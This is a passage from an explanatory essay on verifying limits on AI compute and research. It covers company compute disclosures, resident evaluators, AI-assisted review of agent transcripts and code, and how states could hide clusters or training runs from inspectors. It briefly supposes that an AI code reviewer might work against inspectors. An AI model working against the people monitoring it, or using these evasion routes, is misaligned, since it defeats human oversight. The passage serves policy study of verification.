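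One week is also short enough that the start or end of a large training run could change the shares considerably. A company that knew the dates in advance could schedule its work around them. Dean and Larsen propose regular disclosure of every period, which avoids both problems.

The filing is also a better model because American companies are liable for false statements to investors, which gives executives more reason to check the numbers than they have with a blog post. Dean and Larsen would first put the account in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move it as soon as possible into financial disclosures or another document that carries serious penalties for false statements.

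Outsiders can also compare a company's account with estimates made without its records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute each of the five largest developers uses for research and inference. The developers rent much of this compute from other companies. Such estimates can be wrong, as the guesses about Anthropic's training runs were, but an auditor can use a large discrepancy to decide where to look.

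### Evaluators inside the company

Auditors who visit every few months see what the company has prepared for them. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will come from several organisations and will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the compute allocation.

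Scher compares such auditors to the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at nuclear power plants since 1978. Those inspectors work for the government, whereas evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can lose their access, and the company may limit what they tell others, as Anthropic did with METR's study. A company can reasonably keep details from competitors, but a regulator should have the right to read the whole report.

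A few evaluators can't read all of an AI company's transcripts. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026. Every week, the company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could use AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, to search the company's data for possible violations.

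Barnett and colleagues gave automated auditors a low rating in 2025, but automated monitoring at this scale would justify at least a medium rating today for a company that wants to be monitored. Scher also considers AI review of code one of the best ways to watch declared organisations. The AI could report that some code breaks the rules without revealing the company's methods to a human inspector. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the review takes place every time, and that the AI is competent and isn't working against them.

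### What rival states can check

A domestic regulator can get most of the information it needs by demanding it. The regulator can compare a company's log with electricity bills and cloud contracts, read the training code, and question staff who face penalties for lying. The main obstacle is that a regulator may lack the legal power to do this, as the one under California's SB 27 would at first.

A rival state has none of these powers unless a treaty grants them. Its inspectors may want to see what the host most wants to hide, such as the model weights, the training methods or a military project. Lifland and colleagues recommend starting with domestic limits and moving to international ones as early as possible, but much of the evidence a government can use to check compliance at home would be unavailable to a rival state.

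The UN board lists methods that reveal less. Inspectors could add tamper-detecting power meters and connection monitors to existing chips and read them remotely. These would show how much energy the chips use and how they communicate, but not what they compute. For more sensitive work, rival states could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where inspectors could re-run samples without either side removing the weights. The centre could be small because checking samples takes little compute.

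None of this reveals a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Clymer thinks it would be difficult to tell whether a country had hidden 5% of its compute. If the country had a million H100-equivalents, the hidden 50,000 could perform 10^25 FLOP in six days. A single site of that size would be hard to conceal because of its electricity use, but several smaller ones might go unnoticed.

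Research needs even less compute. According to Scher, about half of the new methods behind two leading open-weight models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Inspectors have a better chance of detecting tests of whether an idea works at scale, because those take more chips.

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research and discusses which would work against secret projects. One of the most useful is to review the code of every large training run in the monitored data centres. If a run uses a method that nobody has published or declared, somebody has probably been doing forbidden research. To avoid detection, a secret project would have to train its models on its own hidden chips rather than on the much larger clusters that inspectors watch.

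Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find the projects themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It could also give international inspectors the right to search a suspected site at short notice. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used the similar right in that treaty, so having the right doesn't guarantee that governments will risk the political consequences of an accusation.

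As long as AI research depends on rare skills, researchers are easier to watch than small clusters. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, and guesses that a criminal ban would reduce their total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a stolen or copied model, so far fewer people could inform on it.

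Barnett and colleagues therefore want governments to start tracking AI chips internationally soon, before any agreement exists. If states agree on limits in 2028, each will have to declare its chips, and the others will want to check that declaration against years of sales and shipping records. Those records will have gaps for chips that nobody tracked.
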